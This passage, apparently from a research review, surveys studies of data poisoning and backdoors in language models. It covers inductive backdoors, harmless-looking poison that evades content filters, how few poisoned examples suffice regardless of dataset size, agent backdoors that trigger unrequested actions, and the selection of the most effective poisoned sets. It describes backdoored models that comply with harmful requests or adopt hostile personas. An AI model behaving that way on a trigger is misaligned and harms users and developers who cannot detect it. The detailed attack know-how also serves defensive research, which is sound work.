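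In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained new models on the same data and measured how often this happens. When the prompt included the formatting, the models said their name was Hitler in 31% of answers. On broader questions, 11% of their answers were "misaligned", meaning here that they expressed harmful or hostile views. The effect is real, but these rates are far below the 90% rates of ordinary backdoors. Three of the five researchers had also worked on the original paper, so this isn't an independent replication.

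Betley and colleagues use the term "inductive backdoor" for one where the training data contains neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Their main example uses the *Terminator* films, in which the same actor plays a killer in the first film and a protector in the sequels. They trained a model only on the protector's goals. When a prompt set the conversation in the year of the first film, the model sometimes adopted the killer's goals. It must have connected that year with the killer through its knowledge of the films.

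In a second, more precise example of the same kind of inference, the training data paired number codes with answers in the manner of various US presidents, and each code contained the president's place in the sequence. The researchers held some presidents back and tested whether the model could work out their codes. In some training runs, accuracy on those presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, while in others it stayed at chance. The runs differed only in their random seed, and training loss was similar in both groups, so a developer could not have told from the loss which models had learned the rule.

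Betley and colleagues offer an explanation based on Bayes' rule. If $D$ is the training data and $h$ is a way of behaving that the model might adopt, then

$$P(h\mid D)\;\propto\;P(D\mid h)\,P(h)$$

The term $P(D\mid h)$ measures how well the behaviour accounts for the data. A modern assistant would hardly ever use only outdated bird names, so this term is tiny for the model's usual persona and much larger for a nineteenth-century one. An assistant that is old-fashioned only about birds would account for the data equally well. The choice between these last two depends on $P(h)$, how strongly the model favours each behaviour before fine-tuning. Pretraining text contains many people from the nineteenth century and probably nobody who is old-fashioned only about birds, so the broader persona is easier for the model to adopt. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after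 seeing the results and say they have no general theory that would predict the next case.

An attacker using this method would have to guess what a model will infer, and might need many trial runs to get it right. Betley and colleagues repeated selected experiments on open models, but they didn't try to poison a realistic training pipeline or test any defence. OpenAI had also switched off its usual moderation checks for the team's fine-tuning jobs, although the team thinks some of the datasets would have passed. The evidence for inductive backdoors still comes only from this team.

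Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) later automated the search for datasets with unexpected effects in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They generated sets of about 150 prompts and responses that look like ordinary training data, fine-tuned a small model on each, and kept the 6,575 sets that made one of eight chosen behaviours more common. About 72% of these also had the intended effect on all five of the other models they tried, so most of the effects are not specific to one model. However, the increases were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data again. These datasets have no trigger, and every example in them is part of the design. The results show that data with hidden effects is common enough to find by search, but not how little of it would be enough to have an effect within a larger dataset.

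### Harmful answers learned from harmless ones

Backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests usually need poisoned examples with harmful responses, which a content filter can remove. Two papers from 2025 tested whether the harmful responses are necessary.

Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations*, fine-tuned four open models on 500 examples each, including 50 poisoned examples whose questions and answers were both harmless. For comparison, they ran five attacks that use harmful responses, including an adaptation of virtual prompt injection. They then repeated all the attacks with an automatic content filter on the data, with refusal examples added, and with both. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave a harmful answer to a harmful request, as judged by GPT-4o.

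| Training data | Five harmful-response attacks, with trigger | Same, without trigger | Harmless poison, with trigger | Same, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the attacker left it | 64–75% | 66–73% | 79.2% | 11.7% |
| After a content filter | 1–17% | 2–15% | 86.7% | 4.2% |
| With refusals added | 52–67% | 0–5% | 81.7% | 0% |
| With refusals and a filter | 0–3% | 0–4% | 67.5% | 0% |

The filter stopped the conventional attacks almost completely but did little against the harmless poison. Results for the other three models were similar, at 69% to 85% after filtering.

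In the first row, the conventional attacks hardly produced a backdoor, since the models were about equally harmful with and without the trigger. In the third row, where the training data included some refusals, the same attacks produced proper backdoors, with the trigger controlling whether the model was harmful. Kong and colleagues treat the first result as a general weakness of poison with harmful responses, but the third row suggests that the weakness depends on leaving refusals out of the training data. Most developers who care about safety would include them.

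The success rates might be lower in other settings, for three reasons. Training made 20 passes through the data, for a total of 1,000 exposures to poisoned examples. The researchers had also tuned the trigger to push models towards compliance even without poisoning, which may explain part of the effect. Finally, the measured rate depends on the judge. In the unfiltered test on Llama-3-8B, it was 100% with a simpler rule-based judge and 79.2% with GPT-4o.

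Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, studied a simpler version they call a compliance-only backdoor, in which the poisoned responses agree to help and contain nothing else. They tested two Llama models, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5-turbo. With more than about 50 poisoned examples, the Llama models gave harmful answers to 60% to 80% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, the smaller model's rate stayed below 15%. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to agree just as reliably but then stopped, so its rate of harmful answers was close to zero.

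Tan and colleagues credit GPT-3.5-turbo's safety training for the difference. But the model may have done exactly what the examples taught, which was to agree and say no more. The Llama models' behavior would then need explaining instead. One closed model is too few to decide between these explanations.

In the main experiments, the responses were harmless but the requests were not, and a filter that reads whole examples could flag them. The attacker also supplied an equal number of ordinary refusals, so an attack with 50 poisoned examples required 100 examples in total. When Tan and colleagues removed all harmful requests from the data, the smaller Llama model's rate fell to about 20% with the trigger, against 5% without it. Kong and colleagues tried a similar bare agreement on four models and measured rates of 6% to 13%. Both teams therefore found that the simplest form of the attack works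 only weakly when all the data is harmless. The high rates in the table depend on a more elaborate design, and only one team has reported results for it.

### What follows for checking data

A content filter checks each example separately for harm. A filter that works correctly would pass all of the harmless poison and the biographical questions, because no single example is harmful and the effect depends on what many examples have in common. A reviewer would have to notice that 90 answers fit the same person, or that one odd phrase always comes with the same kind of reply.

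Someone who knows what to look for can find the poisoned examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a full description of the attack and its target. The model flagged every poisoned example in both the Hitler dataset and the Israeli dishes dataset, with almost no false alarms. A defender would rarely have such a description. A cruder check, which compares word frequencies with those in clean data, caught every poisoned example in the Hitler dataset but none in the Israeli dishes dataset.

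Their own attack was harder to detect. They instructed a language model to favour a particular target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, had it answer ordinary questions briefly, and then removed every answer that hinted at the target. Models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the target. The informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of this poison, no better than its false-alarm rate on clean data. GPT-4.1, trained on the data left after the judge's filtering, still named the target as its favourite in 22% to 66% of answers, depending on the target.

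But this attack needs control of much of the dataset. The main tests poisoned every example. In smaller tests, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. Someone who publishes a complete dataset could carry out this attack, but an annotator who contributes a few dozen examples could not.

People are not much better at predicting such effects. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read a dataset and choose which of eight behaviours it would encourage. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets encourage several behaviours. A frontier language model scored 86%, although much of its lead over the participants came from repeatedly choosing one behaviour that two thirds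 of the datasets encouraged.

Reading the data may not be enough, so a developer also has to test the trained model, and the usual test questions can fail to reveal the problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary chat data and deliberately insecure code. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer in a code-like format, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% when insecure code made up only 20% of the mixture.

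The model had learned to associate the bad behaviour with the kind of prompt in which it occurred, although nobody had designed that format as a trigger. It is therefore sensible to repeat safety tests in the formats, topics and languages that appear in the fine-tuning data, and in other languages that users are likely to write in. This would probably have exposed the Hitler persona, because its formatting appeared in 90 prompts in the data. It would be much less likely to expose an inductive backdoor, because the trigger does not appear in the training data.

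## Experiments that vary the number of poisoned examples and the size of the model

Suppose an attacker can plant a backdoor with 50 poisoned examples when a fine-tuning set has 1,000 clean ones, and the developer then collects a hundred times as much clean data. If success depends on the poison rate, the attacker now needs 5,000 poisoned examples. If it depends on the poison count, 50 are still enough, although they make up only 0.05% of the data instead of nearly 5%. Writing $k^*(n)$ for the smallest number of poisoned examples that works alongside $n$ clean ones, the two hypotheses are

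$$k^*(n)=\frac{r}{1-r}\,n\quad\text{(fixed rate } r\text{)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad k^*(n)=c\quad\text{(fixed count } c\text{)}$$

Collecting more clean data is a defence if an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned examples, but not if it depends on their number. In the second case, a larger dataset may even help the attacker, who has more places to insert the same few examples. The UK AI Security Institute notes that earlier research had assumed a fixed percentage of poisoned data. Most experiments can't be used to distinguish between these hypotheses because they add poison to a dataset of fixed size, so the number and percentage of poisoned examples rise together. To separate the two effects, researchers have to vary the amount of clean data as well.

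### Pretraining with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

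The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The team had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can only be measured once the model has learned to refuse such requests.

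The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, well above the team's success threshold of 50. It failed with 100 documents. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter one, so if success had depended on the proportion of poisoned documents, the larger model would have needed about 5,400 of them. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training for all sizes, especially with 500 documents.

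However, in most of these runs the model and the dataset grew together. Larger models usually learn more from each example, which could have offset a diluting effect of the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the data vary dataset size separately from model size, but only over a fourfold range and for models up to 2 billion parameters. They make a strong diluting effect unlikely but don't rule out a weak one.

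Developers also train on far more text than Souly and colleagues did. The first stage of Olmo 3's training used 5.9 trillion tokens, about 23 times the largest corpus in their experiment. With that much text, even a 32-billion-parameter model would be trained on well over 100 tokens per parameter, while the highest ratio they tested was about 40. Gibberish may also be unusually easy to teach. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a backdoor for AI agents fired on at most 1.4% of prompts by the end of training when the poison rate was 0.01% or 0.0005%.

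### Changing the mixture in a partly trained model

Souly and colleagues also tested a second behaviour, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, and trained for 300 steps at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, regardless of the poison rate.

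They also tested whether clean text seen before the attack makes a model harder to poison. They took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into training and trained them on entirely poisoned batches, all at the same learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights). The attack reached a high success rate on all three after four batches, although the last checkpoint had seen about four times as much clean text as the first.

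Four of these batches contain about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. The difference in behaviours may explain some of this gap, but how densely the poison is packed probably matters too. When the team put more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. A batch produces one update whether it contains one poisoned example or a thousand, so packing more into a batch doesn't add updates. If this is right, the number of poisoned examples is a useful measure mainly because a real attacker's examples would be spread thinly, with each one contributing to a different update.

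### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data over a much wider range. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Each dataset combined poisoned examples, an equal number of harmful requests paired with refusals, and ordinary harmless instructions. They made a single pass through the data in batches of 32, ran each setting five times, and highlighted the median result.

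Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. To summarise the results, the team used a program that searches for simple formulas that fit a set of measurements. With $k$ poisoned examples in a dataset of size $n$, it found

$$\mathrm{ASR}(k,n)=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

Solving for the number of poisoned examples that gives a success rate $s$ shows how weakly the requirement depends on $n$:

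$$k=\frac{\ln\ln n-\ln\ln(0.86/s)}{\ln(1/0.86)}$$

The formula depends on dataset size only through the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. For 80% success, it gives about 30 poisoned examples at $n=1{,}000$ and about 34 at $n=100{,}000$. If the number had to grow in proportion to the dataset, the larger dataset would need about 3,000.

The formula is better evidence of this slow growth than of the exact counts. The rate it predicts can never exceed 86%, but one of the team's models, trained with 100 poisoned examples in 1,000, complied with 96% of triggered requests. The team also warns that many other formulas would fit the data and that small changes to the data could produce a different formula.

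The same team fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. The harmful-request backdoor needed more poisoned examples in this model than in Llama. The team couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models. They give precise counts for a second backdoor, which made the model answer in German. Its success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. Most settings had only two or three runs, and many in the largest dataset had one. The number needed could therefore have risen somewhat within that range, but it clearly didn't grow a hundredfold along with the dataset.

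The German experiment is in one way a stricter test than the Llama experiment. The Llama experiment increased the number of harmless instructions, which have little to do with harmful requests. In the German experiment, the clean examples were the same kind of question as the poisoned ones, but with English answers and no trigger, and even a hundred times more of them barely protected the model.

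The learning rate had a bigger effect. With 1,000 examples in total, raising GPT-3.5-turbo's learning-rate setting from 1 to 16 lowered the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Llama also needed fewer at higher learning rates.

The order of the data also mattered, and the attack was most effective overall when the poisoned examples were shuffled among the clean ones. When the team put all the poisoned examples at the end and kept the learning rate constant, 100 worked very well but 20 did not. In this setup, the attack needed fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 clean ones than after 10,000, so clean data offered some protection when it came first. The team has no good explanation for this, and it differs from the Pythia result, where earlier clean training made no difference. When the learning rate fell towards zero, a schedule many developers use, poisoned examples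 at the end had little effect. Poisoned examples at the start mostly failed because the clean training that followed weakened the backdoor, although in one setting 20 examples worked better at the start than at the end.

### Other tests of a fixed count

Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern with their compliance-only backdoor. In both Llama models, the rate of harmful answers levelled off at around 50 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000 or 10,000 examples in total. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to agree with around the same number of poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000 and 2,500. When they removed all harmful requests from the data, the models needed about 150 examples to agree consistently.

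*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines a different behaviour, in which poison makes a model reveal parts of its fine-tuning data. The researchers kept the number of poisoned examples at 100 and increased the dataset from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. The share of near-verbatim extractions stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% in one model and between 6.0% and 6.3% in another. Without poison, it was below 2% in both. In a third model, 50 poisoned examples worked about as well as 100, so these tests may have used more poison than the attack needed. If so, the attack would still work after some dilution under either hypothesis.

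Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a model to favour a particular politician under certain conditions. Activation rates were similar, from 55.5% to 64.5%, at poison rates of 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125%. Each run included about 48,000 exposures to poisoned examples, so the results also show that a fixed number of exposures can remain effective when mixed with more clean data, but not how few exposures would be enough.

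### A sweep on tool-using agents

A backdoor can change an agent's actions as well as its text. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to add an unrequested action when its context contained a certain kind of date. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted a run as successful if the model took the unrequested action on at least 90% of triggered requests.

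No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common from about 1,000. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than the poison rate. In their data, success also rose fairly clearly with the rate, from 0 of 18 runs below 15% to all 4 runs above 65%, although they write that grouping the runs by rate gives no steady trend. The one dip in the middle could easily be chance. This trend doesn't contradict their conclusion, because runs with higher rates also tended to have more poisoned examples.

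Other comparisons in the sweep are more convincing. With the smallest benign set, the attack failed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even though 750 would make up 49% of the data. In two runs with larger benign sets, the attack succeeded when poisoned examples made up less than 25% of the data. But the amount of benign data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues. Every run also made two passes through its data, so runs with more benign examples had more training steps.

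Some attacks with more than 1,000 poisoned examples still failed. In four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, which differed only in their random seed, the models took the action on 23.1%, 88.6%, 99.6% and 99.7% of triggered requests. The first two runs count as failures under the 90% rule, although the second missed the threshold by only 1.4 percentage points. The final training losses were within 0.007 of one another, so a developer couldn't have told from the loss which runs had a working backdoor. Four seeds are also too few to estimate the probability of success, and Pallakonda and colleagues point out that two successes in four could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

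The benign examples had a clearer effect on when the backdoor activated. The table covers only the 63 successful runs. A "false activation" means that the model took the unrequested action on a prompt without the trigger.

| Benign examples | Successful runs | Runs with at most 2% false activations | Median false activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
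| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

False activations stayed at or below 2% in 31 of 36 successful models when poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, but in only 7 of 27 when they did. With too few benign examples, a model learns the action but not the condition for it, and it misbehaves so often that ordinary testing would probably expose the backdoor. The attacker therefore needs benign data to keep it hidden.

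These results come from one model, trained with LoRA, and cover one trigger and one action. The task may also be harder than most, because each poisoned conversation had a benign version with the same request but a different date, so the model had to distinguish between nearly identical prompts.

### When clean data strengthens or weakens an attack

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where clean data made the poison stronger, whereas both hypotheses assume that it either dilutes the poison or does nothing. In one experiment, the team took the bird-name data that Betley and colleagues had used to give GPT-4.1 a nineteenth-century persona, put a person's name in front of 600 requests that had outdated bird names as answers, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. When test questions included that name, the model showed the persona in about 8% of its answers.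 Adding 20,000 examples with other people's names and modern bird names raised the rate to 71.9%, while the rate for other names stayed low.

The effect was even larger when the training data contained only lists of numbers. A copy of the model instructed to speak German wrote 5,000 poisoned lists, all in response to prompts with a particular name. A model trained on these alone never answered in German. Adding 100,000 ordinary lists made it answer in German to 72.0% of prompts with that name. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not raise the rate from zero, and using twenty times as many raised it to at most 4.0%. When the dataset was fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked with 30% of them poisoned and was zero when all of them were.

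Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If every training example contains both the task and the trigger, the data can't show which of them the new behaviour depends on. Training tends to link the behaviour to the task, so it doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task show that the behaviour doesn't depend on the task alone, so it must depend on the trigger. The benign examples in the agent experiment plausibly had the same effect.

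However, more clean data can't make up for having fewer poisoned examples. When Clarke and colleagues cut the number of poisoned bird-name examples from 600 to 100 and kept the total number of examples the same, the rate at which another model showed the persona fell from 77.3% to 7.7%. The type of clean data also matters, not just the amount, since unrelated instruction data weakened the effect instead of strengthening it.

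Clean data weakened the topic attack by Yan and colleagues. The normal examples they added about Joe Biden paired the trigger with ordinary answers, which directly contradicted the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues used an invented phrase as their trigger, so their clean data almost certainly never contained it and did not contradict the poisoned examples in the same way.

This suggests that the two hypotheses could be reconciled if an attack's success depends on the poison's share of the examples that contain the trigger, rather than its share of the whole dataset. For a secret phrase, that share stays at 100% however large the dataset becomes, so only the number of poisoned examples would matter. For a popular topic, a hundred times more data would bring roughly a hundred times more normal examples about it, and the attacker would need to add poisoned examples in proportion. Alpaca's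 seven instructions that mentioned Biden, for example, might become about 700 in a dataset a hundred times larger. None of these studies tested this by increasing the data around a topic trigger a hundredfold.

The poison rate also matters when the aim is to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the text used to pretrain small language models and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. With a poison rate $\varepsilon$, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

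$$\Delta(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. Simple theory predicts $a=2$, because a small amount of poison shifts the weights in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and near its minimum the loss rises with the square of the shift. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and much of the paper is an attempt to explain why. Halder and colleagues didn't test any backdoors, so their formula doesn't conflict with a fixed count. Corrupted text without a trigger competes with clean text for the model's ordinary behaviour, and more clean text gives the correct patterns more weight.

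### Do larger models learn from poison faster?

Larger models may learn faster from a given amount of poison, which could explain why Souly and colleagues needed no more poisoned documents for their largest models than for smaller ones. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested this in fine-tuning in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They trained 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, for five passes over 5,000 examples, of which 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned. Because the dataset's size never changed, these experiments cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their proportion.

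The three target behaviours were answering harmful requests, giving negative answers about Joe Biden, and writing insecure code when the prompt stated a certain year. Only the code behaviour was a backdoor. A language model scored responses for each behaviour from 0 to 1, and Bowen and colleagues subtracted the score the tested model had received before fine-tuning. They estimated how the increase in score varied with the logarithm of model size, allowing for differences between model series and poison rates. The last column assumes natural logarithms.

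| Behaviour | Coefficient on log size | p-value | Rise in score for a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Negative answers about Biden | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Insecure code (backdoor) | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

Larger models learned more from the same poisoned data on average, but the evidence is weakest for the backdoor, where the trend was not statistically significant. In Google's Gemma-2 series, larger models appeared to learn less on the first two behaviours. The smallest Gemma-2 model was unusually vulnerable, which could explain the reversal even if the larger ones were not especially robust. Without Gemma-2, the trend was significant for all three behaviours after five passes through the training data, but this is modest support at best because the researchers excluded the series after seeing the results.

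The trend for harmful answers may also partly reflect the greater ability of larger models. Answers score higher when they are specific and convincing, and a larger model can write better ones once it stops refusing. Souly and colleagues give this as one reason they preferred to measure a switch of language. All the models in the comparison also started with the same learning rate, which may not have suited every size equally.

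Experiments by Shu and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues showed no consistent effect of model size. Small models seem unlikely to have a large advantage, but it's too early to say that every larger model will be easier to backdoor.

### Why the thresholds differ

The table below lists the number of poisoned examples that worked in several of these experiments. The pretraining experiments, the GPT-3.5 experiments and the Llama runs by Tan and colleagues all made one pass through the data.

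| Experiment | Definition of success | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, pretraining, Souly and colleagues | Perplexity rises by more than 50 | More than 100, at most 250 |
| Switch to German, GPT-3.5-turbo, Souly and colleagues | ASR above 80% | 50 to 90 |
| The same, with the highest learning rate | ASR above 80% | 20 |
| Harmful answers, Llama, Tan and colleagues | ASR stops rising | About 50 |
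| Agreement, harmless data only, Tan and colleagues | Agreement near 100% | About 150 |
| Unrequested action, Qwen3-4B, Pallakonda and colleagues | ASR of at least 90% | At least 750, more often 1,000 |

The number of examples needed depends partly on what the model has to learn. Lamerton and Roger provide the most direct comparison, because they trained two kinds of backdoor under matched conditions. The model learned a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger in under 1,000 samples, with activation close to 100%, but learned the more complex political behaviour much more slowly. In the sweep by Pallakonda and colleagues, the agent had to distinguish between very similar prompts, which may be why it needed so many examples.

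The number of poisoned examples needed to produce the same behaviour depends on the learning rate and how many times training repeats the data. Wan and colleagues' attack was far weaker after two passes through the data than after ten. For GPT-3.5-turbo, changing only the learning rate changed the number needed by a factor of 4.5. The proportion of poisoned examples in the dataset wouldn't reveal either effect.

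The definition of success matters most near the threshold. In the main experiment by Tan and colleagues, Llama models trained on about 50 poisoned examples almost always agreed to triggered requests, but went on to give a harmful answer only 60% to 80% of the time. The backdoor would seem nearly perfect if success meant agreement, but would not count as a backdoor at all if success meant giving a harmful answer 90% of the time.

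For these reasons, neither 50 nor 250 is a safe limit for another dataset. To find out how much poison a particular training process can tolerate, a developer would have to test it with its own learning rate and number of passes, and repeat each test with several seeds. A single failed attack wouldn't be enough, since one of the four otherwise identical agents had a success rate of 23% and another had 99.7%.

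## Experiments on which examples are poisoned

In most poisoning experiments, researchers draw the poisoned examples at random from a larger pool, train a model on them and report the attack's success rate. This measures the effect of an average set. An attacker who can train models privately can try many sets and publish only the most effective one, so a test with random examples can understate the worst case even when it uses the same number of poisoned examples.

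The gap can be large because a few sets often work far better than the rest. Muhamed and colleagues trained a shopping agent 750 times, each time with a different random pair of poisoned examples and the same clean data. The attack succeeded 8.5% of the time on average. At least half of the pairs had no effect, but the best pair reached 84%. In another task, which taught a model to refuse ordinary requests, 82% of random sets had a success rate of zero. A tester who tried five random sets in that task would see no successful attacks about 37% of the time, and might wrongly conclude that this amount of poison was harmless.

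Researchers had already tried to improve on random choices, mostly by optimising one part of an attack. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Good Attackers*, trace the idea of selecting examples to work on images, which found that some poisoned examples contribute much more than others. They optimised both the trigger word and the choice of examples for small text classifiers. With 15 mislabelled film reviews, or 0.22% of the data, the attack succeeded 91.6% of the time, while correctly labelled poisoned examples had to make up about 1% of the data to pass 90%. Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, optimised only the trigger and picked their 40 poisoned examples at random. Their triggers worked well on FLAN-T5, where a fixed rare word did almost nothing, but on Llama-2-7B the fixed word did more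 damage in both sentiment tasks. Neither team searched for the examples that work best together.

### The search for the best set

Muhamed and colleagues fixed the model, the clean data, the trigger, the target behaviour and the number of poisoned examples, and varied only which examples they poisoned. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the pool of candidates and $R(S)$ is the success rate after training on the set $S$ together with the clean data, the attacker wants

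$$S^*=\underset{S\subseteq\mathcal{P},\;|S|=k}{\arg\max}\;R(S)$$

Each trial run measures $R(S)$ for one set, and the attacker can do at most $B$ runs. Even thousands of runs would cover a negligible share of the roughly $10^{21}$ possible sets of nine examples from a pool of 900.

The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on three tasks, each with a fixed trigger phrase. Training made 50 passes through the data for a small version of each task and 100 for a full version.

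| Task | Behaviour after the trigger | Small version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Refuses an ordinary request | 4 poisoned, 200 clean | 9 poisoned, 900 clean |
| Command | Outputs a destructive computer command | 5 poisoned, 100 clean | 9 poisoned, 900 clean |
| Compliance | Agrees to a harmful request | 2 poisoned, 100 clean | 5 poisoned, about 1,000 clean |

A response counted as a success if it contained the target text, so the compliance task measures whether the model agrees, not whether it then gives harmful help. Tan and colleagues found that the two can be very different.

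Muhamed and colleagues report that attack success in the full refusal task ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples were poisoned. Random sets averaged 20%, and the best set their search found reached 80%. Sets chosen purely for their high influence scores, which estimate each example's effect, got 3% to 6%. For someone who normally tests with random examples, the relevant gap is between 20% and 80%.

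They also set $k$ to the smallest number of examples that had some success in initial tests. In the full tasks, for instance, the attack never succeeded in those tests with four or fewer examples. With many more than $k$ examples, a random set would probably work about as well as a carefully chosen one. The experiments therefore show how much the choice can matter when an attacker has barely enough poisoned examples, and it may matter less with other numbers of examples.

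### Influence scores

An influence score estimates how much a training example would change a model's behaviour without actually training on it. Most versions use the example's gradient, which describes how the loss on that example changes as the weights change. If one training step on example $z$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the loss on another example $z'$ falls by roughly

$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta')\approx\eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta)$$

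where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The product on the right is large when both examples push the weights in the same direction. To choose poison, an attacker lets $z'$ stand for test prompts with the trigger, each paired with the target response. The attacker then scores every candidate and takes the $k$ highest. TRAK, a widely used method, also reduces the weight of directions in which the clean data already pushes strongly.

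Picking the top $k$ assumes that the effects of the examples simply add up. The actual success rate of a set can include further terms:

$$R(S)=c+\sum_i a_i u_i+\sum_{i<j} b_{ij}\,u_i u_j+\cdots$$

Here $u_i$ is 1 if example $i$ is in the set and 0 if it is not. The $a_i$ are individual effects, and each $b_{ij}$ describes the interaction between examples $i$ and $j$. If $b_{ij}$ is negative, the two examples are redundant, because together they achieve less than the sum of their separate effects. If it is positive, they are complementary. An additive score leaves out the interactions.

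Muhamed and colleagues prove that ranking examples by their individual scores can lead to a bad choice even when every score is exactly right. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the pool has two groups of four examples. Each example in group A is worth 1 point, and each one in group B is worth 0.9, but every pair from group B adds another 0.5. Choosing the four examples with the highest individual scores selects group A, which is worth 4 points, even though group B contains six pairs and is worth $4\times0.9+6\times0.5=6.6$.

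The small refusal task gave a similar result in a real model. Muhamed and colleagues built a set of poisoned examples one at a time, training a model with each possible addition in turn and keeping the best. The attack succeeded 0% of the time with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. With other sets of four, it succeeded 0% of the time using copies of the best example and 49% using the four examples that worked best individually.

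The jump from 0% to 76% is not strong evidence of interaction by itself. A response counts as a success only if the model's most likely output contains the refusal, so each example could have steadily raised the probability of the refusal before the success rate changed. But this threshold can't explain the other two results. If the effects added up and the total only had to pass a threshold, four copies of the best example would work at least as well as any other set of four, but they didn't work at all.

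Influence scores can also misrank individual examples. Muhamed and colleagues compared TRAK's ranking with the measured effect of each example on its own. The correlation was 0.52 for refusal, 0.23 for command and −0.17 for compliance, and the example TRAK ranked highest was never the best one. In the small compliance task, the ten sets that TRAK ranked highest all had a success rate of 0%, while random sets averaged 28%.

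Searching a larger pool for high-scoring examples can make the attack less effective. On SmolLM-360M, a much smaller model, TRAK found sets with higher scores when the pool grew from 900 candidates to 50,000, but the attack's success rate fell from 36% to 16%. From the larger pool, TRAK selected more examples whose influence it overestimated.

Part of the problem is that the highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another. Penalizing similarity raised TRAK's success rate to 76% in the full refusal task, close to the new search's 80%, but to only 49% in the command task, where the new search reached 69%. The TRAK figures are the best from a range of penalty settings, so an attacker who had to choose a setting in advance might do worse. The strongest refusal sets also covered varied subjects. But the ten examples most common in the best refusal sets did not overlap with the ten most common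 in the best command sets, so a defender can't rely on a general list of dangerous examples.

### Learning from trial runs

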